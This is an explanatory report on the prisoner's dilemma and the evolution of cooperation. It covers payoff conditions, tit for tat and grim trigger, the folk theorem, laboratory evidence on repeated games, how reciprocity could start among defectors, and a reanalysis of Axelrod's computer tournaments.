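# The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Evolution of Cooperation as an Explanation of Human Society

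## The account and the game it rests on

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Since about 1980, political scientists and biologists have used a repeated version of this game to explain how cooperation could arise among creatures that put themselves first. Their work underlies one of the best-known accounts of why human society exists.

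The account has to explain why people cooperate in ordinary life. They share food with neighbours who are not their kin, sell goods to strangers, keep promises that have become inconvenient and obey rules when nobody is watching. In many of these cases somebody could gain by cheating, as when a neighbour eats today and shares nothing next week, or a buyer takes the goods and never pays. Help within families is easier to explain. As Stevens and Duque (2016) recount, William Hamilton proposed in 1964 that an act that reduces an individual's own reproduction can still spread the individual's genes if it helps relatives who carry some of the same genes. But most people in a large society are not close relatives, so kinship does not explain cooperation among them.

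In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) asks when people who pursue their own interests will cooperate without a central authority to police them. Most later writers have put the problem in this form. Thomas Hobbes had thought that only a strong government could make such people cooperate. Axelrod's answer is that the prospect of meeting again can be enough. To see why cooperation needs any support, it helps to start with two people who will never meet again.

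### The game played once

Two players, Ann and Ben, each choose without knowing the other's choice. The table gives Ann's payoff first and Ben's second, using Axelrod's numbers.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting on a cooperator (5). R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (0). The exact numbers do not matter. A game is a prisoner's dilemma, on Axelrod's definition, if it meets two conditions:

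T > R > P > S, and 2R > T + S.

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for her in both cases, so she does not need to know what Ben will do. Game theorists say that defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. Ben can reason in the same way, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 by both cooperating.

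This argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. Ann does not have to believe that Ben is selfish or even rational. Talking beforehand does not help. If Ben promises to cooperate and Ann believes him, she still gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. Her own promise would change her choice only if breaking it lowered her payoff, which it does not in the basic game.

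The requirement that 2R exceed T + S means that two players who meet repeatedly do worse by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout. With the numbers above, if Ann exploited Ben in one round and Ben exploited Ann in the next, each would average 2.5 (5 in one round and 0 in the other), less than the 3 they would get by cooperating. If T were 7, the average would be 3.5, and alternating would be the best arrangement.

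By cooperating, Ann gives up 2 points if Ben cooperates and 1 point if he defects. Ben gains 3 points from her cooperation if he cooperates and 4 if he defects. So each player can give the other a large benefit while giving up little, roughly like a hunter with more meat than one family can eat. Trade has the same structure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, while Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, and the values add up. If both keep their caps, each has 1. If they swap, each has 2. If only one hands over a cap, that person has 0 and the other has 3. Both conditions hold here, and would hold for any values as long as each person prefers the other's cap. So a simple exchange between people who cannot make each other deliver is a prisoner's dilemma, which is a good part of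 the game's appeal to anyone who wants to explain a whole society.

### What the payoffs stand for

The points can be money, satisfaction or number of offspring. Axelrod does not require Ann's points to be comparable with Ben's. For example, a journalist may get an inside story from a deal, while the official who leaked it gets a favourable article. The players also need not be rational or choose consciously. They can act from habit, imitation or instinct, and Axelrod applies the framework even to bacteria, which respond to what other organisms around them are doing.

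How a successful strategy becomes common depends on what the points represent. If they represent money or satisfaction, people may adopt the strategy because they have worked out that it benefits them or have seen others prosper by it. If they represent offspring, the strategy spreads because those who inherit it leave more descendants, and nobody has to notice that it works. The two processes can favor different strategies, since what makes a person rich does not always give that person more children. An argument that counts offspring for early humans and money for modern markets has switched from one process to the other, and the account is vulnerable to this mistake.

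The payoffs already include any concern a player has for other people. If Ann would feel three points' worth of remorse for cheating Ben, her T is 2 instead of 5, so cooperating is her best reply to cooperation and she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod therefore regards self-interest as a mild assumption, since it means only that concern for others does not always settle whether to cooperate with them. The objection that people are kinder than the game supposes concerns how often they face a prisoner's dilemma, and does not affect the reasoning about the game.

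### Equilibrium and evolutionary stability

The rest of this report uses two ideas of stability. The first comes from the mathematician John Nash, who considered sets of strategies, one for each player, in which every player's strategy is a best reply to all the others (*Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, 1950). Such a set is now called a *Nash equilibrium*, and no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, offer a test. The strategies are in equilibrium if nobody wants to reconsider after all the players announce their strategies at once.

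Mutual defection is the only cell in the table where neither player can gain by switching alone. When both cooperate, either player gains 2 by defecting. When one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gains 1 by defecting too. When both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

Holt and Roth describe several uses of the equilibrium concept. The most important here is as a *self-enforcing* agreement, which each party keeps out of self-interest provided that the others do, without an outside power to make them. An agreement to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma is not self-enforcing. Courts can enforce agreements, but judges and police have incentives too, and Holt and Roth note that much of modern game theory models enforcement as further moves in the game. This is the right approach for a theory of society, because it stops the theorist from assuming an honest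 police force to explain why people are honest.

The other idea comes from biology. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, one that rare mutants cannot invade once nearly everyone uses it. Let E(a, b) be the payoff to a player using strategy a against one using b. Strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy m, either E(s, s) is greater than E(m, s), or the two are equal and E(s, m) is greater than E(m, m). In words, if natives are the players using s, a mutant either does worse against natives than a native does, or does equally well against natives but worse against mutants than a native does. Writers on reciprocity often use a looser test, which counts the natives as safe if no mutant does better against natives than they do. The difference matters because a mutant that does as well as the natives can still spread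 by luck.

Defection in the one-shot game meets the stricter test, since a lone cooperator among defectors gets 0, while defectors paired with each other get 1. Now suppose that a share x of the population cooperates, the rest defect, and pairs form at random. A cooperator then averages 3x, and a defector averages 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Defectors are ahead by 1 + x, so they do better at every mixture, and their lead is largest when almost everybody cooperates. If strategies spread in proportion to their success, the population moves from all cooperation to all defection, and the average payoff falls from 3 to 1. Selection alone does not prevent this, so cooperation can survive only if something about the situation is different.

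### Where the game came from

The game began as an experiment to test Nash's idea. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with a military brief, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to Holt and Roth, they wanted to show that the Nash equilibrium would not always predict what people do, and players often managed some cooperation in that experiment and many later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Nash, commenting on a draft of Flood's report, observed that a long series of rounds is a different game from a single round. He added that if there is no fixed last round, there is an equilibrium in which players cooperate until someone defects and always defect after that. This footnote contained the central idea of the later theory almost from the beginning.

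Albert Tucker, who had supervised Nash's thesis, saw the payoffs on a blackboard at RAND and made up a story to explain them to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. A prosecutor holds two prisoners in separate cells. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Tucker's handout of May 1950 was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma" (Rasmusen 2005). The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

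In biology, Robert Trivers's *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971) modelled how natural selection could favour helping an unrelated individual who helps in return, and how it could work against cheaters. Trivers applied the model to fish that clean other fish, to birds' warning calls and to human beings. Axelrod, whose concern about nuclear war had led him to game theory, then worked with Hamilton, and their 1981 article in *Science* combined the repeated prisoner's dilemma with evolutionary stability. Axelrod's book followed three years later.

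### The account in six steps

As an explanation of human society, the account makes six claims.

1. *Repetition makes cooperation self-enforcing.* When two people are likely enough to meet again, each does best by cooperating with a partner who returns cooperation and answers defection with defection.
2. *Selection or learning takes populations from defection to reciprocity.* Strategies that do well become more common, and reciprocal ones do well. The standard example is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.
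3. *The situations people had to master were of this kind.* Sharing food, trading and keeping the peace were repeated prisoner's dilemmas.
4. *What works for pairs works for large groups.*
5. *Institutions hold for the same reason.* Courts, markets and states last because the people who run them and live under them gain by keeping to the rules as long as others do.
6. *They would go on holding with advanced AI*, meaning AI systems that match or exceed people at most economically and militarily useful work.

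Axelrod argues for steps 1 and 2 at length. Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, summarizes the conclusion: cooperation based on reciprocity can emerge and prove stable, provided that the future matters enough to the players. Axelrod supports step 3 more loosely. The book treats the prisoner's dilemma as very common in both personal and international relations, but this does not show that it was *the* problem early societies had to solve. Step 4 goes beyond the basic model, in which a player may deal with many others but only with one at a time. Axelrod outlines an argument for step 5, which is that a government cannot impose whatever it likes and has to set rules that most people find it profitable to obey most of the time. Step 6 was not in the original account and extends the same reasoning to a new kind of agent.

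The steps also need different kinds of evidence. Step 1 is mathematics and can be proved. Step 2 is partly mathematics and partly a matter of how strategies actually spread. Steps 3 and 5 are about human history, and no theorem can establish them. If step 3 were false, steps 1 and 2 would still be true of the game, but they would be much less relevant to how people came to live together. Step 5 could be true even if step 4 were false, if institutions held large groups together by some means that pairs do not have.

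That last possibility is a serious one, because the basic model leaves out much of what societies use. Axelrod's players cannot make enforceable threats or commitments, learn how a partner has treated others, stop interacting with each other, or change each other's payoffs. Real people have contracts, gossip, the option of leaving, and fines, and any one of these can change the game. Suppose Ann and Ben could each refuse to play, and a refusal by either gave both of them 2 points. Ann's best reply to a defector would then be to refuse, since she would get 2 points instead of 1, and defection would no longer dominate. Axelrod leaves such remedies out because they are often unavailable. This is a sound method, but it leaves open the historical question of whether people ever had only repeated interaction to rely on.

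### Three questions in one

"Why do people cooperate?" can mean at least three things: how cooperation began, why it persists, and why it took the form it did. These questions are easy to confuse in this account because the word "evolution" seems to cover all three. A proof that a pattern is stable explains why it would last once established, but not how it arose or, if other patterns are also stable, why people ended up with this one.

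Axelrod's favourite example, the United States Senate, shows the difference between explaining why cooperation lasts and explaining how it began. Senators help colleagues and expect help in return, by trading votes and in many other ways. It is easy to see why this lasts, since senators have to work with each other again and one who never returned a favour would soon stop receiving any. How it began is harder to explain. Early observers described political Washington as a place of "falsehood, deceit, treachery". Axelrod argues that later senators need not have been better people, because they had become more likely to deal with the same colleagues again. Turnover in Congress at each election fell from about 40 per cent in the republic's first forty years to 20 per cent or less by the 1970s. This fits the theory well, but much else changed in Washington over the same period, and we cannot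 tell from the history of one legislature which change led to the cooperation.

The incentives don't determine what form reciprocity takes. People could have exchanged other favours and followed other rules about what counts as repayment. Reciprocity doesn't have to produce anything good, either. Two firms that dominate an industry can both keep prices high because each expects the other to do the same, and Axelrod counts this as cooperation in the same sense, along with most forms of corruption. The reasoning that explains why neighbours share food explains a cartel equally well. The payoffs alone therefore can't explain why a society has one, the other or both, and an explanation has to draw on the society's history.

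## Why repetition can make cooperation pay

In a *repeated* game, Ann and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma in rounds. After each round, both learn what the other did, and there is a probability w, the continuation probability, that they will play again. The second round therefore takes place with probability w and the third with probability w². A game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, which is ten rounds if w is 0.9. A player who gets x points in every round played can expect a total of x + wx + w²x + … = x/(1 − w) points.

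Between real people, w depends on things like their health and how often they move away. Impatience has the same effect as a lower w, since an impatient player gives later rounds less weight.

### When tit for tat resists invasion

Suppose everybody plays tit for tat. Any two players then cooperate in every round, and each expects a total of R/(1 − w), or 3/(1 − w) with the standard payoffs. Ann wants a strategy that would earn her more.

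She could always defect. Ben would cooperate in the first round and defect in every later one, so she would get T once and P from then on, or T + wP/(1 − w) in total. That is no better than cooperating if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2.

She could also defect and cooperate by turns. Ben would copy her one round late, so she would get T, then S while he paid her back, then T again. This is worth (T + wS)/(1 − w²), and it is no better than cooperating if

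w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 2/3. Alternating is harder to deter than constant defection here, because Ben forgives Ann each time and she can exploit him again. The table shows what she can expect against tit for tat.

| w | Average rounds | Ann plays tit for tat | Ann always defects | Ann alternates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
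| 0.9 | 10 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

Ann has infinitely many other strategies, but Axelrod showed that if neither of these two beats tit for tat, no other strategy does. Ben's next move depends only on Ann's last one, so at any point he is about to cooperate or about to defect. The chance of another round is always w, so if a move is best for Ann in one of these situations, it is best every time that situation comes up. She therefore only has to decide what to do when Ben is about to cooperate and what to do when he is about to defect. If she cooperates when he is about to cooperate, he keeps cooperating and she gets R in every round, as she would with tit for tat. If she defects instead, she must then either keep defecting, which is always defect, or cooperate each time to win him back, which is alternating.

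With the standard payoffs, tit for tat holds if the players expect to play at least three rounds on average. A bigger temptation, T, raises the number of rounds required. The fraction (T − R)/(R − S) is below 1 only if 2R exceeds T + S, the second condition in the game's definition. If T were 7, the fraction would be 4/3, and no probability of meeting again would be high enough.

Tit for tat passes only the looser test of stability, because a player who always cooperates does equally well among tit for tat players.

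### Harsher punishment, and whether to believe it

The strategy in Nash's comment on the RAND experiment, to cooperate until someone defects and always defect after that, is now called *grim trigger*. Alternating doesn't help Ann against it, because Ben never cooperates again after she defects. Once she has defected, her best course is to keep defecting, so cooperation requires only that w be at least (T − R)/(T − P), or 1/2. When w is between 1/2 and 2/3, grim trigger can sustain cooperation but tit for tat can't. The drawback of grim trigger is that a single mistake ends cooperation for good.

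The punisher must also be willing to carry out the punishment. Suppose Ben defects once while Ann cooperates, then goes back to tit for tat. If Ann retaliates, as tit for tat requires, they take turns exploiting each other, and she can expect 5/(1 − w²). If she lets it pass, they return to cooperating, and she can expect 3/(1 − w). Letting it pass is better for her whenever w is above 2/3, the same range in which the threat of retaliation would deter Ben. Ben could work this out and defect, counting on Ann to forgive him.

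Game theorists rule out such threats by asking for a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is still a best reply after any history, including histories the strategies would never produce. Two grim trigger players meet this test when w is at least 1/2, because after a defection each expects the other to defect for ever, and defecting is the best reply to that. Tit for tat generally fails the test. Its failure matters less if people retaliate out of anger or habit, since they will then carry out a threat even when doing so leaves them worse off.

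### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

Now suppose that Ann and Ben know they will play exactly ten rounds. No rounds follow the tenth, so they treat it as a one-shot game and both defect. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on back to the first. This argument, called *backward induction*, works for any known, finite number of rounds. It shows that always defecting is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

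The argument for defection works backward from a known last round, so it doesn't apply when the end is uncertain. The chance of another round is always w, so defecting puts the same expected future payoffs at risk in every round. A game that lasts three rounds on average can therefore support cooperation, even though cooperation would unravel in a game known to last exactly a thousand.

Backward induction needs a moment when the players are certain that no further round can follow. There is no reason to think that people ever reach such a moment, even though nobody lives for ever and every relationship therefore has a latest possible last round. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, the economists Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) answer a version of the worry about a latest possible last round as it applies to laboratory games.

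People don't follow backward induction very closely even when the last round is fixed. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one. In the new experiment, people played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds each, with a new partner for each game. In the eight-round game with the milder temptation, the share of players who cooperated in the first round rose from 80 per cent in the first fifteen games to 88 per cent in later games, while the share who cooperated in the last round fell from 9 to 3 per cent.

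Players were learning to cooperate up to some chosen round and defect after it. The best reply to a partner who will first defect in round seven is to start defecting in round six, so cooperation broke down earlier as players gained experience, but the change was slow. When Embrey and colleagues used a model of how their subjects learned to simulate much longer experience, cooperation was still declining but remained well above zero in the conditions most favorable to it. Backward induction correctly predicts the direction of change but poorly predicts what people do in the meantime.

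The argument assumes that Ann and Ben are each sure the other will reason it through. In 1982 David Kreps and three colleagues showed that some doubt about this can make it rational to cooperate for many rounds, because defecting could end cooperation with a partner who might be a reciprocator.

### The folk theorem

When the game has no known end, many outcomes besides full cooperation and full defection can be equilibria. Multiplying a player's expected total by 1 − w gives an average per round, which lets us compare these outcomes. On a graph with Ann's average on one axis and Ben's on the other, the four cells of the payoff table are the points (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1). As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, these points are the corners of a four-sided figure, and its edges and interior are the other pairs of averages that can be reached by mixing the cells. All the pairs in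 the figure are *feasible*.

Ann would reject some of these points because she can guarantee herself at least 1 per round by always defecting. Ben can do the same. Removing every point that gives either player less than 1 leaves a kite with corners at (1, 1), (4⅓, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4⅓).

By the *folk theorem*, for any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than P, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has a subgame perfect equilibrium with exactly those averages whenever w is close enough to 1. In other games, P is replaced by the lowest payoff that the other players can force on someone who responds as well as possible. James Friedman published a version in 1971, and Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published a more general one in 1986.

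In the proof, the players follow a sequence of moves that produces the desired averages, and if either departs from it, both defect forever. A player who departs gains in one round but loses in all the later ones, so neither departs when w is high enough.

Some of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose that Ann cooperates in every round while Ben alternates between cooperating and defecting. She averages roughly 1.5 points a round and he averages roughly 4. If she ever defects, both defect from then on. At w = 0.9, in a round when Ben is due to cooperate, Ann can expect a total of 15.8 points if she keeps cooperating and 14 if she defects. When he is due to defect, she can expect 14.2 if she keeps cooperating and 10 if she defects. So she puts up with an arrangement that looks much like tribute, and it enforces itself just as fair cooperation does.

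Always defecting is also an equilibrium at every value of w. Against a partner who will defect whatever she does, Ann loses a point each time she cooperates and gets nothing for it later. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible without making it the expected result. The economist Ken Binmore has criticised Axelrod for giving so much weight to one strategy when so many others can be equilibria. Step 1 still holds if it is made conditional, so that cooperating is best when the other player is likely enough to return it.

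Suppose Ann thinks Ben will play either grim trigger or always defect. For grim trigger to do at least as well for her as always defecting, she has to be certain that Ben will play grim trigger if w = 0.5. The probability she needs falls to 1/2 at w = 0.6, 1/5 at 0.75, and 1/17 at 0.9. More repetition makes it less risky to try cooperating, even though defection remains an equilibrium. Economists call cooperation *risk dominant* when a probability of 1/2 or less is enough.

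### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters create an uncertain end by drawing a random number after each round. Two people play for money, usually on computers, until the draw stops them, and then each starts again with a new partner. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, also ran games with a fixed last round for comparison. Cooperation was about four times as common at w = 0.75 as in one-shot games, and more common with a random end than with a fixed one of the same expected length. This is good evidence that the prospect of another round itself increases cooperation.

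Earlier results had been weaker. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play one game at each value of w against a programmed opponent, and first-round cooperation rose only from 19 per cent at w = 0.105 to 36 per cent at w = 0.895. Dal Bó and Fréchette think that the players had too little practice. They pooled the raw data from 15 papers, with 2,415 people and 157,170 choices, and estimated what would happen with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs as people gained experience. In the first game, the estimated rate of first-round cooperation was 49 per cent at the low w and 62 per cent at the high one. By the fifteenth game the estimates were 20 and 81 per cent. (Most of the people in the pooled data came from the two economists' own experiments, but the main results also hold in everyone else's.)

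People thus start out fairly cooperative whatever the value of w, then adjust with experience. In games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, 34 per cent of players cooperated in the first round of their first game and 14 per cent in the first round of their seventh. In games where it could be an equilibrium, the figures were 51 and 49 per cent. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011) had reported the same decline and concluded that cooperation lasts among experienced players only if it can be an equilibrium.

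However, people often fail to cooperate even when cooperation is an equilibrium. At w = 0.875, cooperation was an equilibrium under each of three sets of payoffs, but 86 per cent of players cooperated at the start of their seventh game under one set and only 30 and 35 per cent under the other two. Even when cooperation was risk dominant, most people did not always cooperate. It became very common only when it was worth trying even for a player with very little confidence that the partner would cooperate.

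*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest large set of human data. It combines earlier studies with a new experiment on 240 people to cover four values of w and three values of R. The other payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. The table gives the share of all choices that were cooperative.

| w | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 21% | 45% |
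| 0.75 | 19% | 60% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 36% | 80% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 52% | 83% | 88% |

With R = 32, grim trigger can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium only if w is at least 0.72, so a w of 0.75 is just enough. Ann would then have to be about 81 per cent sure that Ben was playing grim trigger before it was worth playing it herself, and only 19 per cent of choices were cooperative. With R = 40 and the same w, she would have to be only 27 per cent sure, and 60 per cent of choices were cooperative. The confidence required is only a rough guide to how much people cooperate, though. With w = 0.95 and R = 32, she would have to be only 10 per cent sure, yet people still defected almost half the time.

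Embrey and colleagues found a similar pattern in games with a known end. They chose payoffs so that an eight-round game with a strong temptation to defect and a four-round game with a weak one required the same confidence in the partner for cooperation to be worthwhile. First-round cooperation was about the same in both games, at roughly half. This suggests that people cooperate more in longer games mainly because they have more to gain from it, rather than because reasoning back from the last round is harder.

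People mostly use simple strategies. Researchers estimate these either by finding the mix of candidate strategies that best fits the recorded choices, allowing for mistakes, or by asking players to write down a full plan. Always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat together accounted for most play in 15 of the 17 treatments that Dal Bó and Fréchette compared. In one experiment that asked for plans, the share of players choosing always defect fell from 53 per cent at w = 0.5 to 14 per cent at w = 0.9, with the same payoffs, while the share choosing tit for tat rose from 5 to 39 per cent. Hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally. So people do punish defection, often with tit for tat, even though its threats aren't credible.

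Kindness seems to explain little of this cooperation. In one study that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, people could choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it wasn't, and they cooperated more when the game would go on. In another, people who gave away more money in a separate task cooperated more than others only in repeated games where cooperation was not an equilibrium.

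Doubt about the partner does not fully explain people's choices either. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against a robot they knew would use grim trigger, which removed any uncertainty about the opponent and any reason to be nice to it. Some people still made mistakes, and some still leaned towards cooperating when it did not pay. The mistakes were related to cognitive ability, but the tendency to cooperate was not.

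Recent experience also affected players' choices. Players were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their last partner had done so, even though their next partner was usually a different person. A previous game of fifteen rounds instead of five added another 6 points. When the confidence a player needs to cooperate is close to the confidence they have, a few early encounters could determine whether they become a cooperator or a defector. Two groups with identical payoffs could therefore behave quite differently because of how their first few games went.

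Kasberger and colleagues point out that people learn to cooperate throughout their lives, not only during an experiment. This may be why so many players cooperate in their first game, even at values of w where cooperation can't last. These experiments are strong evidence that repetition can sustain cooperation among people who already half expect it, but they can't show how cooperation would begin among people who had only ever met defectors.

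## How reciprocity could start among defectors

Suppose everybody in a population always defects, except one newcomer, Ann, who plays tit for tat. With w at 0.9, two defectors who meet can each expect 10 points from the relationship. Ann cooperates in the first round, gets 0, and defects from then on, so she can expect 9 points from each relationship. The gap is one point at any value of w, so if strategies spread according to their success, hers dies out.

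Trivers's theory of reciprocal altruism explains why two people who return each other's help both benefit. In one example, a drowning man has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody jumps in, while a rescue attempt carries a one-in-twenty chance that both men drown. If the man later rescues his rescuer from the same danger, each has faced a total risk of about one in ten instead of one in two. Trivers expected such exchanges in long-lived species whose members stay in one area and depend on each other in small groups, because the same individuals then meet repeatedly. But the first rescuer in a population of defectors takes the risk and isn't rescued in return.

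### Kinship and clusters

Axelrod and Hamilton proposed two ways reciprocity could start among defectors, one of which is kinship. Full siblings share half their genes by descent, so to see roughly what selection favours between them, we can add half of Ben's payoff to Ann's. If Ben defects, cooperating is then worth 2.5 to Ann (0 plus half of 5) and defecting is worth 1.5. She does better to help him, so universal defection is no longer stable. If Ben cooperates, she gets 4.5 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so with these payoffs she still does slightly better to exploit him.

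Animals often can't tell exactly who their relatives are, because paternity may be uncertain and group boundaries unclear. A partner who returns help is more likely to be a relative with the same inherited tendency, so selection favours helping those who help back and withdrawing from those who don't. This conditional helping can then spread to pairs who are less and less closely related and, if w is high enough, to individuals who aren't related at all.

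Axelrod and Hamilton thought a hermaphroditic sea bass might fit this account. The fish pair up and take turns laying eggs, which takes much more energy than supplying sperm. They spawn up to ten times a day, a few eggs at a time, and pairs tend to break up if the partners don't share the roles evenly. The species may once have been sparser and more inbred, in which case early partners would often have been relatives. This history is a guess, and although reciprocity could plausibly start among relatives, nobody has observed it happen.

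The other way out is clustering, which doesn't require kinship. Suppose that a few tit for tat players arrive together and that a share p of each one's meetings is with the others. At w = 0.9 a member expects 30 points from a fellow member and 9 from a defector. The defectors hardly ever meet anyone from the cluster, so they go on getting 10. The cluster does better if

30p + 9(1 − p) > 10,

which means that p must exceed 1/21, or about 5 per cent. A member with twenty regular partners needs only one of them to be a fellow reciprocator. The cost of trying to cooperate with a defector is one point, while a relationship with another reciprocator brings 20 points more than two defectors get from each other.

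The reciprocators have to find each other, though. If everyone meets at random, p is the reciprocators' share of the population, and each defector can exploit each reciprocator it meets once. Reciprocators then need a larger share, equal to the confidence Ann needed in her partner before cooperation was worth trying.

| w | Share of a member's meetings that must be with the cluster | Share of the population needed if everyone meets at random |
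|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1/9 | 1/5 |
| 0.9 | 1/21 | 1/17 |
| 0.99 | 1/201 | 1/197 |

The values in the two columns are close when w is high, but they describe very different events. In a population of a million with w at 0.9, nearly 59,000 reciprocators would have to appear at once if individuals met at random. A cluster of ten could be enough if its members met each other about 5,000 times more often than they would by chance.

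Geography can help reciprocity start among defectors, because neighbours meet often and copy each other. *Twenty Years on* (Hoffmann, 2000) reviewed two decades of simulations that followed Axelrod's. In some of them, by Martin Nowak and Robert May, players sit on a grid and imitate whichever neighbour is doing best. Patches of cooperation survive because players at the edge of a patch copy successful cooperators further inside. Hoffmann's own simulations suggested that local imitation matters more for this result than local interaction. The cluster argument is therefore incomplete without some reason why early reciprocators lived or traded near each other. Such a reason is easy to imagine for people, but it has to come from outside the game.

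Axelrod and Hamilton also claimed that the process doesn't run backwards, and compared it to a ratchet. If a cluster of defectors arrives where everyone plays tit for tat, then at w = 0.9 the defectors get 14 points from each native and 10 from each other. However often they meet each other, they average less than the 30 that natives get. No other strategy can outscore the natives either. Members of a cluster can't average more than 3 points a round with each other, which is what natives already get, and when tit for tat is stable nobody can do better than that against the natives.

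The argument is correct, but it covers only invaders who would have to outscore the natives. Players who always cooperate can become common among tit for tat players by luck, without outscoring them, and defectors could then exploit these cooperators.

### The two tournaments

A strategy with a foothold also has to do well among whatever other strategies are present. Axelrod tested this in 1979 with a computer tournament. Researchers from five disciplines sent in fourteen programs. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two programs that cooperated in every round got 600 points each, and two that defected in every round got 200 each. Axelrod ranked the programs by their total points over all matches.

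Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won with an average score of 504. Anatol Rapoport, who had studied the game since the 1960s, submitted it. Eight programs were *nice*, Axelrod's word for a strategy that never defects first, and they took the top eight places with averages from 472 to 504. The best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs got about 600 from each other, so their results against the rest decided the order among them. For example, tit for tat scored 597 against a program called Downing, while grim trigger scored only 207 against it and finished seventh overall. The complete scores appear in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015), where Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol.

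Tit for tat won by scoring well with many opponents. It can't outscore its opponent in any single match, because it defects only after the other player has.

Axelrod then circulated the results and invited entries for a second tournament, which tit for tat also won. He received 62 entries from six countries, many of them from computer hobbyists, and again added a random program. Players no longer knew how long a match would last. The rules gave each round a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last, but in practice Axelrod drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair. The original report lists only four. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, inferred the fifth from the average of 151, which gives matches of 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds.

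Axelrod also turned the second tournament into a simulated population. In each generation, a program became more or less common according to how well it had scored against the programs then present. The weakest programs disappeared first, which removed the victims that exploitative programs depended on. One exploiter, by Paul Harrington, which had finished eighth in the tournament, spread for about two hundred generations but was extinct by the thousandth. By then, Hoffmann reports, about three quarters of the population were reciprocators, and tit for tat was the most common program.

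These results are good evidence that reciprocators can outlast exploiters in a mixed population when relationships are long. They are much weaker evidence about a world of defectors, because reciprocators were plentiful from the start. In the reconstructed second tournament, programs cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds. Knight and colleagues point out that entrants knew tit for tat had won before, and that many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated easily with it.

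### How much depended on the field

The Fortran code of all 63 strategies has survived, though the final code that Axelrod used to run the tournament has not. Knight and colleagues got the strategies working again and reran the tournament 25,000 times, because some programs make random choices. Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original tournament, won about 31 per cent. It plays much like tit for tat, but it can break out of a run of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent seems to be random or mostly defecting. The original runner-up, by Danny Champion, dropped to twelfth. Its surviving code contained a bug, which the team corrected, and nobody knows whether the bug affected Axelrod's results.

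So tit for tat was a deserving winner that could easily have lost on another day. Both teams also changed the conditions.

| Conditions | How tit for tat did |
|---|---|
| Second tournament, rerun 25,000 times | Won 63% of reruns |
| One, two, three or four newer strategies added | Won 85%, 72%, 61% and 75% of the resulting tournaments |
| Second tournament, with 1% of moves flipped by accident | Finished below Borufsen's program, which came tenth |
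| 272 strategies, without errors | Finished outside the top 16 |
| First tournament, replayed in two stages | Won 11% of replays |
| First tournament, ranked by matches won | Came last |

Researchers had used computers to train most of the best strategies in the field of 272. These strategies cooperated with each other and exploited weaker opponents. The best of the 1980 programs, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. When accidental moves were added to the original field, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and the winner cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds. This test is slightly unfair to the original entrants, as Knight and colleagues acknowledge, because many of them would probably have written more forgiving programs if the rules had included errors.

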